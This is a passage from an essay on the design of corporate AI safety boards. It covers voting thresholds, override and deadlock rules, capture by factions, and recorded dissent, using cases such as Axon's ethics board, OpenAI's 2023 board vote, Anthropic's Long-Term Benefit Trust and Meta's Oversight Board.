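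A safety board can copy the fixed periods and the escalation to named people. It has no shares to trade, so its charter needs a different final step that neither faction wants. For example, the charter could let the company release the model after 30 days of deadlock, but only to a small group, under outside monitoring and without publishing the weights. Neither side would get the launch or the refusal it wanted. This would be a poor compromise for a model whose danger lies in misuse by a few skilled people, or in what it might do during testing, so the board would need the power to exclude such cases by a minority vote.

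### Override by the company

An override differs from a deadlock because the ethics board has reached a decision and the company acts against it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that directors could override a decision only with the same voting majority as the ethics board achieved. This is appealing because a narrow decision would be easier to overturn than a near-unanimous one.

An override rule that requires "the same majority" should specify whether it means the share the charter required or the share the safety board reached. Suppose a nine-member safety board needs a simple majority and rejects a launch by seven votes to two. On a company board of seven directors, matching the required share takes four votes, and matching the share reached, 78%, takes six. Under the second reading, safety board votes beyond those needed for a decision can still make it harder to override, and only a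 unanimous company board can override a unanimous decision.

Even so, a matching-majority rule may restrain a company less than it appears to. The directors owe duties to the company, hear mostly from its management and may be used to voting together. Seven directors who always agree can match any majority the safety board produces. The rule is stronger if it counts only directors without a management job, or if someone other than the company's investors chooses at least some of the directors.

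Publishing reasons would put a different kind of pressure on the company, because before the launch the directors would have to state that they had overruled the board, reply to its main objections and give their names. Outsiders could then judge the reply, and a later accident would embarrass directors who had replied carelessly. FEC cases are a precedent for making the people who prevail explain themselves. When a 3–3 vote ends a case, the courts treat the three commissioners who voted to dismiss it as the controlling group for that decision. A safety board's charter could likewise ask the members whose votes caused a deadlock to write down why.

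A company may have good grounds to withhold details of a dangerous capability when it publishes its reasons, but it can use the same grounds to say almost nothing. A charter could let the company publish a shortened version while a regulator or an outside evaluator reads the full one. A directors' vote and published reasons work best together, because the vote shows that the directors took responsibility and the reasons show whether they considered the objection.

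### The Axon case

In 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 to recommend against a narrow pilot study of Taser-equipped drones, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Police would have used the drones only where they might spare an officer from firing a gun. The Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers* gives the reason as the company's failure to consider all the possible safety risks. Because the members knew they were only advisers, they set out the controls they would expect if Axon ran the pilot anyway. They had also begun a public report.

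On 2 June, a few weeks after the vote, Axon announced a much larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places, where they could be activated through AI-powered surveillance. The members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that its operating principles required consultation before such an announcement. Nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon said the same day that it was halting the plan, as The Star's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as nine on ethics board resign* (2022) reported.

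Twelve board members voted in 2022, and The Markup, the Washington Examiner and Fortune (2022) all put the board's size at twelve. Schuett and colleagues count eleven, but their figure comes from Axon's 2019 report, and the board had probably gained a member since then. The nine resignations therefore left three members. Only eight members had opposed the pilot, so at least one of those who resigned had supported it or been willing to let it go ahead.

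A matching-majority rule would have done little here. The board's advice did not bind Axon, so there was no decision to override. If the vote had been binding, Axon would have needed two-thirds of its directors to run the pilot, but it could have argued that drones in schools were a separate project that the board had never voted on. An override rule therefore has to cover the subject of a vote as well as the motion itself. If a board rejects a narrow use of a product, the charter should treat broader or riskier uses as rejected too until the board votes on them.

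Axon did give public reasons for building the drone. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, argued in a press release that the only current answer to a mass shooter was another person with a gun. He told the Associated Press that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Neither argument answered the board's objections to surveillance and untested risks. A duty to publish reasons would have had to require Axon to reply to the board before the announcement.

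The resignations and the publicity stopped the plan within four days, which the 8–4 vote had not done. But members can resign only once, and afterwards Axon was free to choose what kind of advice it wanted. Later that year it announced a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products, and it went on to buy a maker of military drones. A company could back its promise to consult the board with a contract that bars it from announcing a product until the board has had a set number of days to vote, and that imposes a financial penalty if it does so anyway. Schuett and colleagues mention contractual penalties as a way to back a board's binding decisions, and such penalties would also work for a duty to consult.

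## How voting rules help or hinder a faction that wants control

Axon could go ahead without its ethics board's approval because the board only gave advice. A company that must follow its board's decisions has a reason to seek control of the board's votes. A board is captured when one faction controls its decisions, whether that is the company's appointees, an investor's allies or a group of outsiders who share an ideology.

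### Passing and blocking

Some factions have enough votes to pass whatever they want, while others can only block proposals they dislike. Raising the voting threshold makes it harder for a faction to pass proposals and easier to block them.

Suppose the three company appointees on the nine-member board always vote together, and each of the six outsiders is equally likely to vote for or against a motion, independently of the others. The table shows how many outsiders the appointees need on their side, and how often they get their way, when all nine vote.

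| Votes needed | Outsiders needed to pass | Chance of passing | Outsiders needed to block | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 89% | 2 | 89% |
| 6 | 3 | 66% | 1 | 98% |
| 7 | 4 | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 5 | 11% | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 6 | 1.6% | 0 | 100% |

Raising the threshold from five votes to seven cuts the appointees' chance of passing a motion by more than half, but it also gives them a veto. If models ship unless the board objects, the appointees can use that veto to block any objection. If the board must approve each launch, they need the votes of four outsiders to get a model released, but they can still veto anything else that needs seven votes, such as a stricter testing policy.

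### The Shapley–Shubik power index

In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to express a voter's power as a single number. Imagine that the members join the supporters of a motion one at a time, in random order. At some point a new arrival gives the supporters enough votes to win, and that member is pivotal. A member's power index is the share of all possible orders in which she is pivotal. For a member i of a board with n voters, it is

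index of i = Σ s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

The sum covers every group that loses without i and wins once i joins, and s is the number of voters in that group. All the voters' indices add up to one.

The company appointees vote as a bloc, so they count as one voter with three votes. With the six outsiders, that makes seven voters, and the bloc is equally likely to arrive in any position. Under a simple majority, it is pivotal if two, three or four outsiders have arrived before it. With fewer than two, its three votes are not enough, and with five or more, the motion has already passed. The bloc is therefore pivotal in three of the seven positions and has 3/7 of the power, or 43%. The outsiders share the other 4/7, about 9.5% each.

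Under a two-thirds rule the bloc is pivotal if three, four or five outsiders arrive first, so its index is again 3/7. Under unanimity it is pivotal only if it arrives last, which gives it an index of 1/7, the same as each outsider.

If the three appointees voted independently, each would have 1/9 of the power, or 33% in total. Voting as a bloc raises their combined share to 43% under a simple majority but lowers it to 14% under unanimity, because three separate vetoes become one.

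The index does not separate the power to pass motions from the power to block them. The bloc scores 3/7 whether the threshold is five, six or seven votes, although its chance of passing a motion falls from 89% at five votes to 34% at seven. Its score is lowest under unanimity, even though it can then block any motion.

The index also assumes that every order of arrival is equally likely, so nobody's opinion is tied to anyone else's. Suppose four of the outsiders form their own bloc in response to the company's, and the board decides by simple majority. The outsiders' bloc now wins with the support of any one other voter, while a majority without it requires the company bloc and both remaining outsiders. The company's share of the power falls from 3/7 to 1/6, the same as that of each unattached outsider, even though the company has three votes and each of them has one.

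Finally, the index takes the motion and the membership as given. A faction may be able to choose both.

### Control through procedure

A faction can win a vote by calling it when its opponents are away. With a quorum of five and a majority of members present, the three appointees can outvote two outsiders, as in the three-vote example under quorum. If the appointees always attend and each outsider attends 80% of the time, exactly two outsiders turn up at 1.5% of meetings. If short notice cuts each outsider's attendance to 50%, that share rises to 23%.

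The Oversight Board's bylaws require at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and two days' notice of a remote one, except in an imminent emergency. The notice must state the meeting's purpose, which may matter more than the number of days, because a member who knows that a launch is on the agenda is more likely to change her plans to attend. A charter that copies the emergency exception should also say who decides what counts as an emergency, and that person should not be the one who wants the vote.

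Written consent lets a board decide without meeting. Delaware law requires every director to sign. If a charter accepted a majority instead, a faction on a nine-member board could collect five signatures privately, and the other four members would learn of the decision afterwards, with no chance to show the signatories a worrying test result first. A board that decides by simple majority in meetings therefore still has good reason to require unanimity for written consent.

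The person who sets the agenda can sometimes choose the outcome when the board has more than two options. Suppose the members can choose a full release, a staged release or no release, and they rank them as follows:

- The three company appointees prefer a full release, then a staged one, then none.
- Three outsiders prefer a staged release, then none, then a full one.
- The other three prefer no release, then a full one, then a staged one. They think a staged release exposes the model to determined attackers without attracting enough ordinary users to reveal its faults.

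In two-way votes on a nine-member board, full release beats staged release by six to three, staged release beats no release by six to three, and no release beats full release by six to three. A chair who wants full release can put staged release against no release first, then the winner against full release. Full release wins, although six members prefer no release to it. A two-thirds rule would not prevent this, because six of nine votes is two-thirds.

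Such cycles cannot occur if every member ranks a staged release, the middle option, above at least one of the extremes. The third group does not, and a board will rarely know in advance whether it has such a group. A simple safeguard is to make the last vote a choice between the surviving option and no release. The model then ships only if enough members prefer releasing it to keeping it in the laboratory.

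A faction can also keep a question off the agenda. At the Oversight Board, co-chairs set the agenda, and only the lead co-chair or a majority of members can call a special meeting. Under that rule, four members of the nine-member board who were worried about a launch could not call such a meeting. The Oversight Board handles its choice of cases better. A committee selects them by majority vote, but a majority of the full board can overrule the committee.

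Recusals change who can vote on a particular decision. Suppose a nine-member board has three appointees who vote together and need two allies for a majority. If the chair excludes two outsiders over old consulting contracts, a majority falls from five to four, and the appointees need only one ally. If she excludes the appointees instead, the bloc has no votes on that decision. A charter should therefore let someone outside the board settle disputes over conflicts of interest.

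### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The best-known vote at an AI company depended on several of these procedures. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business. Its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) established a corporation without stock, so no shareholders could vote out the nonprofit's directors.

Six directors sat on OpenAI's board in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were the researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

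By Brockman's account, Altman was asked on Thursday night to join a call at noon on Friday. There, all the other directors except Brockman told him that he was fired. A few minutes later, on another call, Brockman learned that Altman had been fired and that he himself had been removed from the board. OpenAI announced both decisions at about the same time. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, learned of the firing only shortly before the announcement.

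More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the decision. His change of mind did not reverse the vote, because removing two directors had left a board of four, on which D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had a majority. Five days after the dismissal, they agreed that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, and the other three directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

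On one reading, the board used its powers as its founders intended. The nonprofit controlled the business so that its directors could act against commercial pressure, and every director except the two being removed agreed to the decision. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, including about the release of ChatGPT, and that warning him would have given him time to undermine the directors before they could act. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, concluded that the previous board had acted within its broad discretion.

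On the other reading, it was too easy for a small majority to act. WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, had led to the decision. OpenAI published only a summary of this review, and the board that commissioned it had taken office as part of the deal for Altman's return.

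I find neither reading sufficient on its own, because the board's composition mattered more than the size of the majority. Four votes out of six is two-thirds, so a two-thirds rule would have allowed the dismissal. A five-vote rule would have prevented it, but only by letting Altman and Brockman veto the removal of either of them. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three left that year without being replaced. On a board of nine, the four would have needed a fifth vote. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

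A longer notice period would have made the decision fairer, but Toner's objection to it is serious. A charter could address both concerns by letting a majority suspend a chief executive immediately for a fixed period while someone independent investigates, and by requiring a second vote after the executive has replied. Employees could still pressure the directors by threatening to leave, a kind of power that no index of votes includes.

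### Control through membership

A faction that can expel its opponents doesn't need to persuade them. Suppose the nine-member board can remove a member by a simple majority of the others, and the three appointees have two allies among the six outside members. Together they have five of the eight votes on any first removal, so they can expel the other four members one at a time. The appointees then hold three of the five remaining seats and no longer need their allies. If removal requires two-thirds of the other members, the first expulsion takes six of the eight votes, one more than the faction has.

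The Oversight Board uses that two-thirds rule, but may consider removing a member only for a breach of its code of conduct. With 22 members, removal would take 14 of the other 21 votes. The managers of the company that runs the board must then approve the removal, with the consent of the trustees who oversee it. Members who have done what their contract requires also have their terms renewed automatically, so a faction cannot get rid of such a member for being a critic by declining to renew their term.

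The co-chairs have weaker protection. The managers can remove a co-chair from that role without a board vote, although the person remains a member. Since the co-chairs set agendas and preside over meetings, the managers have some influence over procedure that they lack over votes. The trust agreement and the company agreement override the charter and bylaws in a conflict, so the power to amend those two agreements matters more than the power to amend the bylaws.

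The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) shows what happens without such conditions. It votes on which vaccines the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention should recommend, and the health secretary appoints its members. On 9 June 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 of them. He said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest, and that without the dismissals the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. Members served staggered terms, which usually stop a new government from replacing a committee all at once, but the secretary could end those terms early.

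Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, and seven of them took part in the first meeting, where they voted 5–1, with one abstention, against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. He added five more members in September. That month the committee split 6–6 on whether to advise states to require a prescription for Covid vaccines, and the chair's vote against the motion decided it. In December the committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending that every baby be vaccinated against hepatitis B at birth.

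Kennedy's supporters can argue that the dismissals ended an earlier capture of ACIP by the vaccine industry. Judging that claim requires evidence about the members' interests and the vaccines. Either way, ACIP's voting rules made no difference to who won, because no voting threshold protects a board whose members one person can replace. The 8–3 vote clears a two-thirds threshold, and Kennedy could have met a stricter one by choosing members more carefully.

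The effective challenge relied on a federal law that requires advisory committees to have fairly balanced membership. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over vaccine policy in July 2025 and later widened the case to cover the committee. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended most of Kennedy's appointments and the new committee's votes while the case continued. No such law covers an AI company's board, so the nearest equivalent is a balance requirement in a contract that somebody other than the company can enforce.

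### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A trust holds special shares, called Class T, in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the five trustees as having no financial interest in the company. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, the shares generally let the trust elect and remove directors for a majority of the authorised seats.

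The trust chooses directors but doesn't manage the company. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), so it would have to elect directors willing to do so. It must also keep its seats filled. In early October 2026, according to the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust had filled three of its four board seats, and the fourth had been empty since May. Other shareholders had filled the remaining three seats, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie.

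The vacancy gave the chief executive considerably more power. With seven directors and one vote each, everyone's power index is 1/7. With six directors and a casting vote, the chief executive's index rises to 1/3 and each of the others has 2/15. If the directors divided according to who had chosen them, a full board would vote four to three for the trust's side, but a board with the vacancy would tie and the chief executive would decide. Directors do not necessarily divide that way, but a majority of the authorised seats gives control only when those seats are filled.

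The company's listing on 19 November 2026 added a second centre of control. The seven co-founders belong to Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors who buy Class A shares have the other 49.9%. As *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out, nobody can outvote the founders on these matters, so the public investors' combined power index is zero.

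Inside Founder LLC, each founder has one vote and a majority normally decides, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes, although some decisions require more founders to agree. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the 50.1% is generally split in proportion to the Class A holders' votes, subject to a quorum. This is a sensible rule for deadlock because neither side can gain control of the whole 50.1% by refusing to compromise.

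The founders keep control as long as enough of them remain. If only three are left, two can direct the founders' share. If fewer than three qualify for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes that share back without payment, while the trust keeps its own. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, making it harder for new shareholders to take over quickly.

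How many votes it takes to change the trust's powers is much harder to establish. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a legal account of the trust, predates the listing. It explains that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust, as a "failsafe" against the trustees. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes this explanation and argues that the arrangement could leave the trust with little real power, depending on details that Anthropic had not explained.

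In October 2026 loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. Any power to dissolve the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint was not public either. The trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms, so if they decide by simple majority, three of them could decline to renew a colleague.

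The listing documents changed the terms again. Libnanews reports that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment, but the article does not state what vote is required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters.

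If that reading is correct, the employees are the trust's main protection against the founders, and OpenAI's experience is a reason to doubt how independent they would be. More than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Employees might behave differently in a dispute over safety, particularly at a company that recruits people who care about it, but they would also own stock whose price could depend on the result.

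The trust influences launches through the directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, and loops lists both as the trust's choices. Under Delaware's default rule, both must attend and agree for the committee to act, but if one resigned, the other could decide alone.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The foundation held only 26% of the equity when the reorganisation closed in October 2025, so its control depends on special voting rights.

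Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) describes the Foundation's "sole power to appoint and power to remove" the company's directors. "Sole" applies only to appointment, which leaves open whether other shareholders can also remove directors. If they can, the Foundation could still choose each replacement, but a large investor group could repeatedly remove directors from a board it disliked.

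The power to appoint directors would mean little if the company could create new shares that also elect them. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) quotes a list of restricted acts in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. They include issuing more Class N shares, which give the Foundation its rights, and giving any other class a vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares. The list also includes certain changes to the certificate and bylaws. Anthropic's Class N shares are different and ordinarily carry no vote.

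This list is a good model for a safety board's charter because it protects the board against changes in who votes as well as in how many votes are needed. A company that promised never to lower its board's six-vote threshold could still add four friendly members. The majority required to change the threshold should therefore also be required to enlarge the board or change how members are appointed.

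The Foundation's independence from the company it controls is less secure, because its directors would mostly be supervising themselves. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that every Foundation director at the time of the reorganisation also joined the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. A second director was also to be off the company's board within a year.

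Because the boards overlap, a majority of the Foundation's directors could also use the removal power against their own minority. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, directors who support a launch could remove an objecting colleague from the company's board, leaving her only her Foundation seat. OpenAI's structure page lists who sits on each board, but not how many Foundation votes it takes to remove a company director. OpenAI's first report on the restructuring was still to come in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain listed what it thought the public and the attorneys general would need from the report.

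## Recorded dissents and minority reports

Board members who are outvoted can still put their disagreement on record, though how much that achieves depends on who reads the record and when. AI boards have differed widely in what they disclose. Schuett and colleagues report that Meta's Oversight Board keeps its minutes private but has sometimes let reporters into its meetings, that Google's council planned to publish a summary of its discussions, and that Axon's board published two annual reports. Members who see no useful way to dissent from inside can resign, as nine did at Axon. Alessandro Acquisti announced on Twitter that he was resigning from Google's council in protest at how Google had set it up.

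### Four forms of dissent

A vote tally gives the number of votes on each side, without names or reasons, but it is more informative than the result alone. If a board's nine members judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, and safe and unsafe models are equally likely, a model known only to have been approved by a simple majority has a 90% chance of being safe. After a vote of five to four the chance is 70%, the same as if one member had judged the model alone, and after a vote of eight to one it is 99.7%. A regulator or a large customer could reasonably ask for more tests after the close vote, but could not learn from the tally what to test.

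A named dissent in the minutes records who objected. Its usual readers are the other members, the company's directors and lawyers, and, after an accident, a court or an investigator. It can protect the dissenter and prove that the company was warned. It has little effect before a launch because few people outside the meeting see it.

When a board includes an anonymous dissent in its published decision, critics can use the argument and a later panel can adopt it. But readers cannot tell whether the same members dissent every time, so they cannot spot a faction.

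A minority report is a separate document that the outvoted members write themselves, so the majority cannot soften it. It can also propose an alternative, such as a staged release with extra monitoring. It is most useful when someone else will review the decision, because the reviewer then has two complete proposals to compare. But it takes time to write, and the minority needs the same evidence and staff help as the majority.

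| Form | Main readers | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Vote tally | Directors, regulators, customers | How far they trust the decision |
| Named dissent in the minutes | Directors, courts, investigators | Who is liable, and whether the company can plead ignorance |
| Anonymous dissent in the decision | The public, later panels | Public argument and later decisions |
| Minority report | Whoever reviews the decision | The decision itself, if the reviewer prefers the alternative |

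### Meta's Oversight Board

Few AI or platform boards publish anything in which a dissent could appear. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, notes that the safety councils of TikTok and Spotify, and the one Twitter dissolved in 2022, advised on policy without publishing reasoned decisions. The Oversight Board is the exception. Under its rules, it promises to publish dissents but cannot name the dissenters.

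Under the Oversight Board's bylaws, a panel's written decision "will" include any concurring or dissenting viewpoints if the panel cannot reach consensus. The charter provides only that the reasons for divergence "may" appear, so including dissents would become optional if the Board dropped the requirement from its bylaws.

The bylaws keep panellists' names out of the decision for their safety, and the charter gives their "independent judgment" as another reason. Members must also keep deliberations confidential and may issue only joint statements, which include all the views from the discussion, so an outvoted panellist cannot write a newspaper article arguing against the majority.

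A dissenter has some control over how the decision describes her view. Under the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), which is not legally binding, the presiding panellist writes the draft or assigns it to a colleague, and all five panellists must approve it before the full Board sees it. A dissenter can object at that stage if the draft misstates her view. She has less control when the Board gives Meta general policy advice, because the lead drafter only "aims" to reflect "significant" minority viewpoints and a simple majority of the panel can approve the text.

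The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) shows the result. The case concerned two posts, one with a video of a transgender woman challenged for using a women's bathroom, the other with a video of a transgender girl winning a state championship race. A majority upheld Meta's decision to leave both up. The text sorts the disagreement issue by issue:

- All members found that neither post broke the hateful conduct rules as Meta had rewritten them in January 2025.
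- They split over whether the posts had broken the earlier version of those rules.
- They agreed that the bathroom post did not break the bullying rules, because the woman in it had not reported it herself.
- They split over whether the athlete, a minor, counted as a voluntary public figure with less protection from abuse.
- A minority also thought that both posts created an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence, and that Meta therefore had to remove them.

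The members agreed about the new rules and disagreed about the old ones, which a vote tally could not have shown. The decision gives no tally, and outsiders drew their own conclusions from the split. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, used the minority's finding on bullying to criticise the ruling. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noticed that the minority view had nearly as much space as the majority's and concluded that a significant minority of the Board would have removed the posts, though a single panellist could have produced the same number of paragraphs. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board presented the split opinions as a sign of how complex the cases were and of the reasonable differences that can remain after careful debate.

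Diritti Comparati's *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2021) found minority views in four of the Board's first ten decisions, none of which gave the number of dissenters. The decision on Donald Trump's suspension contained four separate minority views, which might have come from four people or from one. The closest parallel the article found was Greece, where courts also publish dissents without names, but the constitution requires them to publish dissents. The article also noted that a Stanford group advising Facebook had recommended separate dissenting opinions. The Board instead includes the minority's arguments in a single text, probably in the drafter's words.

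On an Oversight Board panel of five, "a minority" means one or two members, but on the nine-member board it could mean one to four. Publishing the tally alongside an anonymous dissent would remove that ambiguity without exposing anyone. Anonymity would also protect members of the nine-member board less than it protects Oversight Board panellists, who are drawn from a much larger membership. The three company appointees would be in the room and would know who had objected, and a technical dissent about biological weapons would point the public to the board's only biologist.

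### Dissent as legal protection for directors

Company directors have a more personal reason to record a dissent, because silence can count as consent. The South Dakota Legislature's *Director presence assent to action taken* treats a director who attends a meeting as having agreed to whatever the board does there, unless she objects to the meeting itself when she arrives, has her dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or gives written notice to the presiding officer before the meeting ends or to the company immediately afterwards. A director who voted in favour cannot dissent later. The time limits stop directors from waiting to see how a decision turns out before they dissent.

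Delaware's rule is narrower. Section 174 of its corporation law, in Justia's *2021 Delaware Code* (2021), covers directors who approve unlawful dividends or stock purchases and does not mention unsafe products. These directors may have to repay the full amount. A director who dissented may avoid this by having the dissent entered in the minutes, either at the time or as soon as she learns of the decision. A director who was absent must do the same to avoid liability.

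Board minutes can still matter in a lawsuit over safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, partly because the minutes showed no regular board discussion of food safety. A recorded dissent on a launch would be evidence that the board had discussed safety. It would also help people suing the company, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer minutes with little detail.

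These rules will apply directly to the committees planned under the White House accord, because their members are directors. They don't help outside advisers, who have no director's liability to avoid. If a company wants such advisers to put objections in writing, its charter has to give them the right to do so, and someone has to be required to read the objections.

### Expert bodies that publish or escalate disagreement

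The European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines tries to agree on whether a drug should go on the market. If it cannot, EU law requires its opinion to give the majority's position and the divergent positions, with the grounds for each. The agency publishes the dissents under the members' names. The European Food Safety Authority's panels decide by a majority of their members, and the authority's founding regulation requires it to record minority opinions and always include them when it publishes a panel's conclusions.

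Recorded dissents helped overturn the EU's approval of Amflora, a genetically modified potato. In 2009 two panel members at the European Food Safety Authority disagreed with their colleagues about the risks of antibiotic resistance genes, one of which Amflora carried. The European Commission approved the potato the next year without sending its revised proposal back to the committees of national representatives, which had split over the earlier version. The EU's General Court annulled the approval for that reason in 2013. It reasoned that the new opinion and the minority opinions together contained more uncertainty than the earlier opinions, so the national representatives might have voted differently. The court did not rule on whether the dissenters were right about the genes.

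At NASA, a team member who loses an argument can accept the decision, disagree but support it, or ask for a formal dissent if the issue is important enough for higher management to review. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations. The next level of management then decides, and the dissenter can appeal, up to the head of the agency. NASA strengthened these channels after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, when investigators found that engineers' worries had not reached the people who could act on them.

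An AI safety board could copy the procedure almost unchanged. If any two members filed a written dissent against a launch, the company's directors would have to read it and reply in writing before the model shipped. The two members would be heard but could not block the launch. This would be slower than a vote alone, and its value would depend on the directors' willingness to change their minds. The procedure works better for questions of fact, such as whether a test was valid, than for questions about how much risk is acceptable, where the directors may simply prefer the majority's answer.

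The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has no votes to record, so it describes disagreement in the text. On the risk that people lose control of AI systems, the 2025 edition reported that some experts considered it implausible, some likely, and some unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This shows ministers the range of views but not how many experts hold each one. If a board wrote its launch advice this way, the company could pick whichever view it liked.

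### Does dissent improve decisions?

The best evidence comes from experiments on groups whose members hold different information. Suppose each of the six outsiders on the nine-member board knows one worrying fact about a model that nobody else does, while all nine know the same three reassuring facts. Each member alone would approve the launch. The board would learn that the model was dangerous only if its discussion brought out all six worrying facts. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

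Groups are bad at using information that only some of their members have. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. When the facts needed to find the right answer were split among members, a situation called a hidden profile, groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. They also spent far more of their discussion on facts everybody already knew than on facts only some members had.

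Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps groups make better decisions. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, giving each member information that pointed away from the best one unless the group pooled it. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate before the discussion hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, and better still when someone already favoured the best candidate. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed. The researchers attributed most of the gain to more intense discussion, and some of it to less one-sided use of the evidence.

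In the experiment, even a mistaken dissenter was useful. On a safety board, an outsider who opposes a launch for a bad reason may still lead her colleagues to review test results they would have skipped. But the groups in the experiment had all the necessary facts between them, and a board does not if the company's tests missed a danger.

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions*, found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences before a discussion paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. Each board member could therefore write down her own view privately first, so that she has a position to defend, and the board could go through the evidence before anyone reveals a preference.

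A board whose members all agree might appoint a devil's advocate, though Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has doubted that this works. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a member who really disagreed with three versions of an appointed advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The real dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three. In a related experiment the same year, an appointed advocate led members to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

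These results concern the thoughts people produced and don't show that their final decisions were better. A devil's advocate may also be better than no critic at all. Schwenk's meta-analysis (1990) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that only received an expert's recommendation. It is therefore reasonable for a charter to call for members who are likely to disagree, and to use an appointed critic as a fallback when nobody disagrees about a launch.

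### How often directors dissent, and at what cost

Under the independent-voting assumptions above, the nine-member board would be unanimous only 4% of the time, but real boards almost always agree. For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5% of the issues they discussed. Management gave them only one option on 99% of the issues.

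Directors who rarely dissent may still be active. The same boards asked for further information on 8% of the issues and took an initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of the meetings they did one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive. A record of votes alone would leave out much of their influence. An AI board's minutes should therefore also record requests for tests and the company's answers, since a refused request may be the earliest sign of a dispute. The companies were partly state-owned, however, and private boards may behave differently.

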